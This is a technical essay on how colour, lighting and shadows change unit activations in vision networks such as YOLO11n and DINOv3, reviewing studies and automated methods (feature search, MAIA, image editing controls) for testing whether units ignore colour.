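Aubry and Russell showed AlexNet 1,331 plain colours and found that they formed a rough colour wheel along the two main directions of variation in FC7. *Transformation Laws in Neural Representations* examines such an arrangement in much more detail. The main experiment used six flat shapes on white: a circle, triangle, rectangle, star, pentagon and hexagon. Each appeared in 72 fully saturated hues, 5 degrees apart on the colour circle, and in four poses that differed slightly in position and orientation. The study recorded activations from an early stage of YOLO11n, a small object detector, and averaged them over the whole image and the four poses, giving one number per unit for each shape and hue.

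#### Harmonics and planes

As a shape's hue goes once around the colour circle, the layer's activations trace a closed loop. The study describes this loop as a sum of harmonics, as Fel and colleagues did for the orientation of a curve.

The first harmonic completes one cycle per turn of the colour circle, and the second completes two. If h is the hue, with red at 0 degrees, a unit with activation 5 + 3 cos h has only a first harmonic. Its activation is 8 for red and 2 for cyan, the opposite hue. A unit with activation 5 + 3 cos 2h has only a second harmonic. Its activation is 8 for both red and cyan, and 2 for the two hues halfway between them. A layer whose units had only a second harmonic could not distinguish opposite hues.

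A plane is the flat, two-dimensional surface in which one harmonic moves the activations. Suppose that, for a circle, three units respond as follows:

| | Activation for a circle | Activation for a star |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 5 + 3 cos h | 9 + cos h |
| Unit 2 | 5 + 3 sin h | 2 + sin h |
| Unit 3 | 7 | 4 |

As the hue changes, the activations for the circle move around a ring of radius 3 in the plane of units 1 and 2. The activations for the star move around a smaller ring with a different centre, in a parallel plane. Once the centre is known, the same rule gives the hue from the angle around the ring for both shapes. The rule doesn't use unit 3, whose activation depends only on the shape.

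#### What the sweep found

The first two harmonics together accounted for 84% to 88% of the variation that hue caused, depending on the shape. Their planes were also nearly the same for every shape. The cosine of the angle between one shape's plane and another's was always at least 0.96, where 1 means the planes are parallel. Changing the hue therefore moves the layer's activations in almost the same directions whether the object is a star or a circle.

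The strength of each harmonic depended on the shape. The first harmonic accounted for 61% of the variation for the circle and 39% for the star, while the second accounted for 28% for the circle and 48% for the star. Opposite hues therefore produced more similar activations for the star than for the circle. A sum of the form g(s) + h(c) would give every shape the same harmonics, so at least some units must respond to a combination of colour and shape that such a sum does not capture.

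To test whether the pattern could predict activations, the study estimated the effect of a hue change from some shapes and applied it to the pentagon and the hexagon. The predictions had a relative squared error of 0.17% to 0.40%. Leaving the activations unchanged gave an error 6.7 to 16.6 times larger, which works out to about 3%. Hue therefore appears to change this layer's activations modestly but very regularly.

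The regularity fades in deeper layers. In YOLO11n, the share of the first two harmonics fell from 87% to 66% over three stages. It fell from 93% to 65% in ResNet-50 and from 94% to 50% in one version of DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on unlabelled photographs. The 84% to 88% figure comes from one early stage of one network and is not typical of networks as a whole.

#### Order without training

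In an untrained copy of YOLO11n with random weights, the first two harmonics accounted for 97.6% of the variation, compared with 86.8% after training. Much of the order must therefore come from the images and the network's design. The first two harmonics also accounted for 95% of the variation in the shapes' average red, green and blue values, each of which rises and falls once during a turn of the colour circle.

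Simple filters can produce a second harmonic without training. For an idealised colour-opponent filter, the pre-activation for a surface of hue h is proportional to cos h, a pure first harmonic. After the ReLU removes the negative half, the first harmonic accounts for 84% of the remaining variation and the second for 15%. If a later unit adds the ReLU outputs of the filter and its negative, as complex Gabors do for light and dark, the sum is proportional to |cos h|, with 95% of its variation in the second harmonic. Training seems to make the pattern somewhat less regular as the network learns other uses of colour.

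#### Reading hue from new shapes

The study also trained a small network to convert YOLO11n's activations into six numbers arranged according to the first two harmonics, so that shifting the hue by a known angle rotates the numbers by a known amount. After training on four shapes, the network estimated the hue of the pentagon and the hexagon with a median error of 3.4 degrees across 64 combinations of saturation and brightness. The error was about 2 degrees for vivid, bright colours and much larger near grey and black, where hue has little effect on the pixels.

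Reading hue from a plain shape is not hard. In a related test on two hues left out of training, a simple classifier using the average pixel colour was off by less than 1 degree. The result matters because the same rule worked on new shapes, after several layers of processing. It worked less well on photographs. For 69 regions with one clear hue, the median error was 8.0 degrees when the study presented each region in a form matched to the training images and 69.5 degrees without that step, compared with 90 degrees for guessing.

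A layer can therefore keep colour in an orderly form even if particular units ignore it, as unit 3 does in the example. The sweep doesn't show how many units ignore colour. The study subtracted each shape's average activations before computing the harmonics, so the percentages describe the pattern of the hue effect, not its size relative to the effect of shape. Plotting each unit's response to hue separately for every shape would show which units ignore hue. Those units would have flat lines, while units that only preserve their shape preferences would have lines that rise and fall without changing the ranking of the shapes.

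### Four ways to change the light

"Lighting" covers several changes, which a renderer can make one at a time. For a matte surface lit by one distant lamp, the value of a pixel in each colour channel is roughly

pixel = paint × lamp × max(0, cos φ)

where φ is the angle between the direction the surface faces and the direction of the lamp.

Dimming the lamp shrinks every contrast in proportion, so a filter without a bias still gives the shapes responses in the same order of strength. Changing the lamp's colour multiplies each channel by a different factor, so it can affect which edges a filter detects. In the earlier example, a filter with equal weights for red, green and blue did not respond to the edge between the orange-red region (200, 50, 0) and the green one (50, 200, 0), because both sum to 250. Under an orange lamp that passes all of the red, 80% of the green and 60% of the blue,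 the regions become (200, 40, 0) and (50, 160, 0). Their sums are now 240 and 210, so the filter responds to the edge even though the shape and paint are the same.

Moving the lamp changes φ differently at each point, which alters the shading. An object that blocks the lamp casts a shadow, which leaves only scattered light on part of the scene and adds an edge where no object ends. A unit might be unaffected by a dimmer lamp but still respond strongly to the outline of a shadow, so a single test of "lighting" cannot cover all four changes.

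### The colour of the light

A grey wall under an orange lamp and an orange wall under a white lamp can produce the same pixels. Colour constancy is the ability to recognise a surface's colour despite such changes in the light. Flachot, Akbarinia and colleagues (2022), in *Deep neural models for color classification and color constancy*, trained networks to do this. They rendered 446,400 pictures, each showing a single object floating in a simple room with six coloured patches on its back wall. The object had one of 2,115 shapes and one of 1,600 standard paint colours, known as Munsell chips. The networks had to identify each object's chip. The main network was small, with three convolutional layers followed by two fully connected ones.

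The researchers trained ten copies of the network under 279 natural lights and ten more under a single neutral daylight. The main test used four new lights, tinted red, green, yellow and blue. The copies trained under varied light typically named the exact chip in 80% of the pictures. The copies trained under one light almost never did, although they had scored 86% under the light used in their training. The network's tolerance of coloured light therefore came from its varied training examples rather than from its design alone.

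Flachot and colleagues also computed a colour constancy index. It compares the size of the network's error with the size of the colour shift that the light caused:

index = 1 − error / shift

If the light shifts the surface's colour by 10 units and the network chooses a chip 2 units from the right one, the index is 0.8. A network that treated the light's tint as part of the surface's colour would score about 0. The copies trained under varied light scored above 0.83 in three quarters of the pictures, which is at the upper end of what people achieve in experiments. They also did better than a standard correction that divides each colour channel by the true colour of the light. One reason may be that light bouncing off the walls reaches different parts of the object in different colours, while the standard correction is the same across the whole picture.

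Flachot and colleagues then changed the surroundings to find out where the information came from.

| Picture | Median index |
|---|---|
| Normal room | 1 |
| Coloured patches removed | 0.62 |
| Patches shown as they look under neutral light | 0.22 |
| Whole room shown under neutral light, object under tinted light | Below 0 |

In the last test, the object's own pixels were the same as in the normal pictures, but the network now treated the tint as part of the paint's colour. Its typical error was 11.4 units, almost the same as the 11.3 units for the copies trained under one light. The network had been getting all its information about the lamp from the surroundings. The copies also differed in how much they relied on the surroundings, as removing the patches lowered accuracy by about 20% in one copy and 60% in another.

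These results make it unlikely that an early shape detector could achieve colour constancy alone. The detector receives only the pixels in its receptive field, and when those show just part of one object, they may be identical for orange paint and orange light. A detector that responds similarly across colours can also tolerate a tinted lamp, but it does so without distinguishing paint from light. Colour constancy also differs from ignoring colour, because the network in this experiment had to discount the light's colour to identify the paint's.

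### The direction of the light and cast shadows

There is less evidence about the direction of light. Aubry and Russell moved a lamp from side to side and from front to back, using 36 positions for their measurements. When they mapped AlexNet's responses to cars, the responses changed systematically with the lamp's position. They reported the share of the variance due to colour and viewpoint, but not the share due to lighting. Rafegas and colleagues later cited the work as showing that specific neurons are sensitive to lighting, but Aubry and Russell analysed whole layers.

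Fel and colleagues found directions in a network's activations that vary with the position of the light. They used DINOv3, a vision transformer trained on unlabelled images, and grouped directions in its final layer into blocks of three, using the same kind of method that had revealed the continuous curve representation in InceptionV1. They rendered twelve objects, including a rabbit, a cow and a teapot, while an artificial sun moved around them at 15 to 90 degrees above the horizon. They then ranked the blocks by how closely each one's contribution to the layer followed the sun's position across all the objects.

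The strength of one block followed the amount of sunlight reaching the object, and its curve matched the true value from the renderer at every height of the sun. The strength of another followed the amount of cast shadow in the picture. Both blocks were active for all twelve objects, so neither was specific to one shape.

Fel and colleagues chose the two blocks because they followed the light across these objects, so some consistency across the objects is unsurprising. Testing the same blocks on new objects would be more convincing. The sunlight block might also respond to bright pixels in general. The researchers moved the sun but did not compare a white object in dim light with a grey one in strong light, where the pixels would match but the lighting would differ. Similarly, the shadow block might respond to a dark stain on the ground that has the same outline as a shadow.

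Even if both blocks represent lighting as described, the network's shape units need not be invariant to it. Fel and colleagues make this distinction when they contrast their blocks, which keep the varying quantity so that it can be read, with complex cells in the visual cortex, which discard the exact position of an edge. Separate directions for light do make invariance possible, since a shape feature can then point in a direction that the light doesn't affect. But a single unit may combine several directions. If its activation is the sum of a shape signal and half of the sunlight signal, it will change as the sun moves, even if the layer represents shape and sunlight in separate directions.

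None of these studies measures how a single shape-detecting unit responds to the same shape as the light moves or a shadow falls across it. The drawn curves used to test 3b:379 were flat, so they had no shading to vary. Arcizet and colleagues came closest, measuring how V4 cells responded to solid shapes lit from four directions.

The missing test would be easy to run on a network. An experimenter could render a bent tube, whose edges form a curve, in 36 orientations and under 36 lamp positions, with and without cast shadows, for a total of 2,592 images. The unit's responses at each lamp position would give a tuning curve for orientation. Comparing these curves would show whether the unit keeps its preferred orientation as the shading changes. The images without shadows would isolate the effect of shading, and comparing them with the shadowed images would measure the effect of shadows. Further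 sets could vary the lamp's brightness and colour. For each orientation, the camera and the tube's path across the image must stay the same at every lamp position, because curve detectors are very sensitive to tiny rotations.

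## Test images chosen or generated by machine

Rendering a bent tube under 36 lamp positions tests whether a unit tolerates a moving lamp, but the experimenter must also think of fog, wet surfaces and stripes to test those. Researchers can leave more of the choice to a machine by searching for images that differ as much as possible while a unit's activation stays high. Alternatively, a language model can describe what a unit responds to and what it ignores, and an image generator can make pictures to test the description. Both methods turn up variations that nobody planned, but they give less control over the images than a drawing program does.

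### Searching for varied images

Feature visualization normally searches for the single image that excites a unit most. In *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*, Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018) point out that this image can be the same for a unit that responds to nothing else and for one that responds to many other images. In the primary visual cortex, for example, a simple cell responds to a striped patch only when the stripes fall in certain places, while a complex cell responds wherever they fall. If the complex cell responds even slightly more strongly to one placement, the optimizer tends to produce that placement, so the image is the same for both cells. Cadena and colleagues ran the optimizer six times on a model complex cell whose response stayed above 80% of its maximum for every placement, and four runs produced the same pattern.

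Their remedy is to optimize a batch of images together, so as to maximize

L = Σᵢ a(xᵢ) + β Σᵢ log P(xᵢ) + λ min d(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here a(xᵢ) is the unit's activation for image i, P(xᵢ) is the image's probability under a model of natural photographs, d is the distance between two images, and β and λ are weights. The first term rewards strong responses, the second discourages meaningless patterns, and the third pushes apart the two images that are most alike. The distance compares the images' activations in the layer before the unit's, rather than their pixels.

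The formula uses the smallest distance because an average can miss duplicates. Suppose six striped patches are meant to cover a full cycle of 360 degrees. If three of them sit at 0 degrees and three at 180, the average distance between pairs is 108 degrees, the same as if all six were evenly spaced 60 degrees apart. But the smallest distance is 0 degrees in the first case and 60 in the second.

A larger λ produces more varied images and weaker responses. Cadena and colleagues doubled λ step by step from 0.02 to 20.48 and kept the largest value at which the average activation stayed above 90% of the maximum. For the 256 units in one early layer of VGG-19, this at least doubled the smallest distance between images and sometimes increased it a hundredfold. Units in a copy of the network with random weights allowed much less variation, so the tolerance to variation comes from training.

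One unit in that layer responds to a circular shape in the lower half of its receptive field. The images the search found for it varied considerably in colour and size, and in which parts of the contour were light or dark. Another unit responds to a dark grid on a lighter background. Its response depended on the grid's colour, but not on the grid's position or orientation or the background's colour. The search found this difference in colour tolerance without anyone choosing the colours in advance.

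However, the 90% threshold applies to the average of the batch. Five images at 96% of the maximum and one at 60% average exactly 90%, so a blue circle could appear in the set even if blue reduced the unit's response by 40%. The images also differ in several ways at once, and a well-placed contour might make up for an unfavourable colour. If colour does not vary within a batch, the unit may depend on it, or the preceding layer may respond to colour so weakly that changing it adds little distance. Because the batch contains only strong images, it cannot be used to test whether colour changes the order of the weaker shapes.

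### Stretching and squeezing

Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, developed a related search called Stretch-and-Squeeze. It uses only a network's responses, not its weights, so physiologists could in principle run it on a living cell. Each run has five steps:

1. A separate search finds an image that strongly excites the target unit. This image is the reference.
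2. An image generator turns 50 random lists of 4,096 numbers into 50 pictures.
3. The program measures how far each picture is from the reference at a chosen stage of the network, where further is better, and how far its activation is from the reference's, where closer is better.
4. It ranks the pictures. One picture beats another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on one. If neither beats the other, the one with the closer activation ranks higher.
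5. It uses the best 30% to produce the next 50 lists and repeats the process up to 500 times.

Tausani and colleagues ran the search mainly on ResNet-50, using both the ordinary network and a robust version trained to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to images. They also tested ResNet-18, VGG-16 and a vision transformer. Most target units were in the last layer, where each unit stands for a category such as "cup".

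The changes depended on where the program measured distance. Searches that measured it in pixels mostly altered brightness and contrast. Those that measured it in an intermediate layer mainly altered texture and colour, and those that used a deep layer tended to alter the viewpoint or the number of objects. Tausani and colleagues call these descriptions approximate, since the pixel search also changed the size of objects.

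For 77 category units in the robust network, the pixel search produced images that were further from their references than typical ImageNet photographs are from one another. Activation fell by 34% on average, which is a small loss for such a large change but would still fail the strict test of constant response. The search also doesn't necessarily preserve shape. When 25 people chose among 12 categories, they recognised the images made for the ordinary network much less often than those made for the robust one. If people can't make out a cup in an image, a strong response from the "cup" unit is poor evidence that the unit ignores a cup's colour.

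Curve detectors are hidden units rather than category units, and Tausani and colleagues also tested 50 units in each of two hidden layers, judging the pictures by eye. The part of the picture that excited the unit stayed clear while its surroundings changed. This helps to identify the feature but does not isolate the effect of colour.

The same program can run in reverse to find the smallest change that silences a unit. In the robust network, an average pixel distance of 72 was enough, compared with 271 for the changes the units mostly tolerated. This is a harsher test of invariance because it looks directly for a counterexample.

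An experimenter could test neuron 3b:379 by fixing a curve's mask and having a program search for the foreground and background colours that lower the neuron's activation most. The two colours would need a fixed difference in luminance, because otherwise the program could erase the curve by making them identical. If even the worst pair it found barely lowered the activation, that would be stronger evidence that the neuron ignores colour than a test of six hand-picked colour pairs.

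### Automated hypotheses and tests

After a search produces images, someone still has to work out what they have in common. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) introduces MAIA, a system that uses GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that handles text and images, for this task. MAIA often starts with the 15 ImageNet photographs that activate a unit most, which can be misleading on their own. It then proposes an explanation, generates or edits images to test it, records the unit's activations and revises the explanation. For example, if a unit seems to respond to bow ties, MAIA can generate images of a bow tie on a pet and on a child.

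Rott Shaham and colleagues evaluated MAIA's descriptions of 100 units in each of three networks. They compared them with descriptions by human experts and by an earlier system that only captioned the photographs that excited a unit most. For each description, a language model wrote seven prompts for pictures that should excite the unit and seven for unrelated pictures, such as a red bus or a field of flowers. The prompts from all the methods were pooled, and another language model selected those that fitted each description best and least. Pictures that fitted MAIA's descriptions excited the units more than pictures that fitted the earlier system's, and often about as much as pictures that fitted the experts'.

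A description scores well in this evaluation if it names something that excites the unit. The evaluation does not test an added phrase such as "in any colour", because a unit that detects masks will respond more to masks than to buses whether or not it prefers red masks.

MAIA's tools made mistakes. The image editor sometimes removed the wrong object, or changed too much or too little. The image generator had trouble leaving things out, as in a request for a flagpole without a flag. Descriptions improved when the researchers substituted a better generator. They report that MAIA was prone to confirmation bias and to drawing conclusions from small samples. They also warn that a dependence may exist even if MAIA finds no evidence of it.

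Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, built a successor that tests its own conclusions. It generates pictures of an object with and without the supposed attribute, compares the average scores for the two sets, and can start again if they are too similar. They tested it on 130 recognition models, each with a known dependence built in, such as a bird detector whose score drops when the bird is not on a beach. Other models depend on colour or material. Repeated self-checks improved the system's performance.

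Comparing pictures with and without an attribute is closer to a test of invariance than comparing masks with buses. But the prompts deliberately vary everything else within each set, so if there are too few pictures, a difference between the two sets' averages could reflect poses or backgrounds that happened to be more common in one set.

Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *AnyBottle*, suggest using such systems to check whether a feature follows colour or shape, but recommend that a person review the result. Their method selects only a few dozen features for a task, so this review is practical.

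### Descriptions of cells in the monkey brain

In *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026) applied a simpler version of the method to 438 cells in V1, the primary visual cortex, and 205 cells in V4. Their system describes each cell once, without revising the description. Like Bian and colleagues, they experimented on digital twins, but their twins predict the responses of single cells rather than patches of cortex.

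The twins predicted every cell's responses to 1.2 million ImageNet photographs. For each cell, Lad and colleagues took the 15 photographs with the strongest predicted responses and the 15 with the weakest. If a cell had too little activity to suppress, they used only the strongest 15. Gemini 3.0 Pro, a Google model, wrote detailed captions for the photographs and condensed them into a description of what excites or suppresses the cell. The description of what excites the cell also listed properties that could change without much effect on its response, such as the object's identity, material or lighting.

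Gemini then wrote 15 prompts that kept the supposed feature and varied the properties thought to be irrelevant. An image generator made the pictures, and the twin predicted the cell's responses. Generators are poor at placing a feature exactly, so the researchers rotated, shifted and resized each picture slightly in many ways and kept the version with the most extreme response. The table gives the share of cells whose best picture passed a given percentile of the responses to natural photographs, and the same share for random photographs adjusted in the same way.

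| | Generated pictures | Random photographs |
|---|---|---|
| V4, above the 95th percentile | 96.1% | 8.8% |
| V4, above the 99th percentile | 84.4% | 0% |
| V4, below the 5th percentile | 97.6% | 13.3% |
| V1, above the 95th percentile | 96.1% | 8.1% |
| V1, below the 5th percentile | 56.6% | 23.5% |

The two columns may not be fully comparable. By definition, a random photograph has a 5% chance of exceeding the 95th percentile, so the best of 15 would exceed it for about 54% of cells, even without rotation or shifting. The 8.8% is far lower, so it probably doesn't come from the best of 15 photographs. The descriptions still clearly help, because the generated pictures exceed the 99th percentile for 84.4% of cells, while the best of 15 random photographs would do so for only about 14% before any adjustment.

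The responses in both columns are predictions, not recordings. Lad and colleagues kept only cells that the twins predicted well, which left 52% of the recorded V4 cells. The V4 twin uses features from a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. If those features tolerate a colour change that the real cell does not, the twin may wrongly predict that the cell tolerates it. The researchers acknowledge that the captioning model, the image generator and the twin may share biases from similar training images, and that the descriptions still need testing on real cells.

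### Why a strong response is not enough

Suppose a unit's activation is 10 for a red curve and 1 for a curve in any other colour, and a language model describes the unit as responding to "curves of any colour". If three of the 15 generated curves are red, the best picture scores 10 and the description passes. The median picture scores only 1, which would reveal the mistake. A test that counts only the best picture therefore shows that the description can produce an image that strongly activates the unit, but it doesn't test any claim that a property, such as colour, is irrelevant.

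The study by Lad and colleagues allowed even less variation in colour. The V1 images were greyscale. For V4, the instructions to Gemini required the feature and its background to keep the described colours, though other properties could vary. The role given to colour therefore depended largely on Gemini's interpretation of the captions. In one case, the description correctly identified an eye-like shape, but the generated images did not fully reflect the cell's tolerance of different background colours.

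Reporting all 15 responses would help, but testing whether the response stays constant requires the activations themselves, because percentiles can hide large differences. Because 3b:379 fires for only 11% of patches, its 95th percentile is about 0.8m and its 99.9th percentile is about 4.7m, where m is the mean of its positive activations. Changing a curve's colour could therefore cut the activation to a sixth and still leave it above the 95th percentile.

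### Turning a red cup blue

Suppose an experimenter prompts an image editor to turn a red cup blue, and a curve detector's activation falls from 10 to 7. The unit may prefer red, but the drop could also come from unintended changes to the image, such as softer shading, a thicker rim and a handle moved by a few pixels. The editor produces a plausible picture of a blue cup, but it may not preserve the original outline exactly.

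To separate the effects, the experimenter can recolour the original photograph directly and also restore the red in the edited picture. The activations might be as follows:

| | Red | Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Original outline and shading | 10 | 9.5 |
| Outline and shading after the edit | 7.5 | 7 |

Changing the colour lowers the unit's response by 0.5 in each row, and the altered outline and shading lower it by 2.5 in each column. The unit responds almost equally to these two colours, and most of its apparent selectivity for red came from the editor's other changes.

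A second change in the picture can also hide the effect of colour. If blue paint lowered the activation by 3 and a sharper rim raised it by 3, the activation would stay at 10 and the unit would seem unaffected by colour.

#### Recolouring the pixels

Direct recolouring starts with a mask of the cup. Swapping the red and blue values of each pixel inside the mask turns a red of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) into a blue of (0.1, 0.1, 0.8). Every pixel stays in place, and white highlights remain white because their red and blue values are equal.

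The swap does change brightness, though. By the luminance formula used for the drawn curves, the red has a value of 0.247 and the blue 0.149, which is 40% lower. The experimenter can correct this by dimming the red version by 40%. Pixels at the edge of the mask mix the cup with the background, so on a coloured background a careless swap leaves a thin fringe along the outline, where a curve detector responds. Photographing or rendering the cup against neutral grey avoids the fringe, since grey has equal amounts of red and blue.

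#### Pairing the edits

Some changes, such as turning china into fur, are too complicated for a simple rule about pixels, so the experimenter still needs a generator and should pass both versions through it. To test colour, the experimenter would have the generator repaint the red cup both red and blue, using the same random starting point and the same wording apart from the colour, and compare the results. If repainting the cup red lowers the activation from 10 to 7.6 and repainting it blue lowers it to 7.2, editing alone accounts for 2.4 of the fall and colour for at most about 0.4. Because the generator may move the handle in one version and not in the other, the experimenter should repeat the comparison with many cups and starting points to see whether the difference has a consistent direction.

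#### Measuring what else changed

Comparing the cup's mask before and after an edit reveals changes to the outline. Intersection over union, calculated on the areas of the two masks, can understate these changes. If a square object 100 pixels wide moves two pixels to the right, the masks still score 0.96, although curve detectors can respond sharply to changes that a person barely notices. The distance in pixels between the two outlines is more informative.

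The experimenter can also compare the brightness patterns inside the masks and check that the background is unchanged. As with the drawn curves, small shifts of the original cup provide a baseline. An edit that moves the outline further than those shifts should not count as a test of colour.

#### Controls with known answers

Drawn curves in the same colours provide a separate check. If 3b:379 responds equally to red and blue arcs with the same mask but differently to generated red and blue cups, the cause may be an unintended change in the cups or a colour effect that appears only in realistic scenes. Recolouring the cups directly can distinguish these explanations.

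The experimenter can also test the whole procedure on artificial units whose behaviour they know, as Rott Shaham and colleagues did to check MAIA's descriptions. One artificial unit could respond to a cup's outline whatever its colour, and another could respond half as strongly when the cup is not red. If the procedure describes both units as unaffected by colour, it cannot show that a real unit is unaffected by colour.
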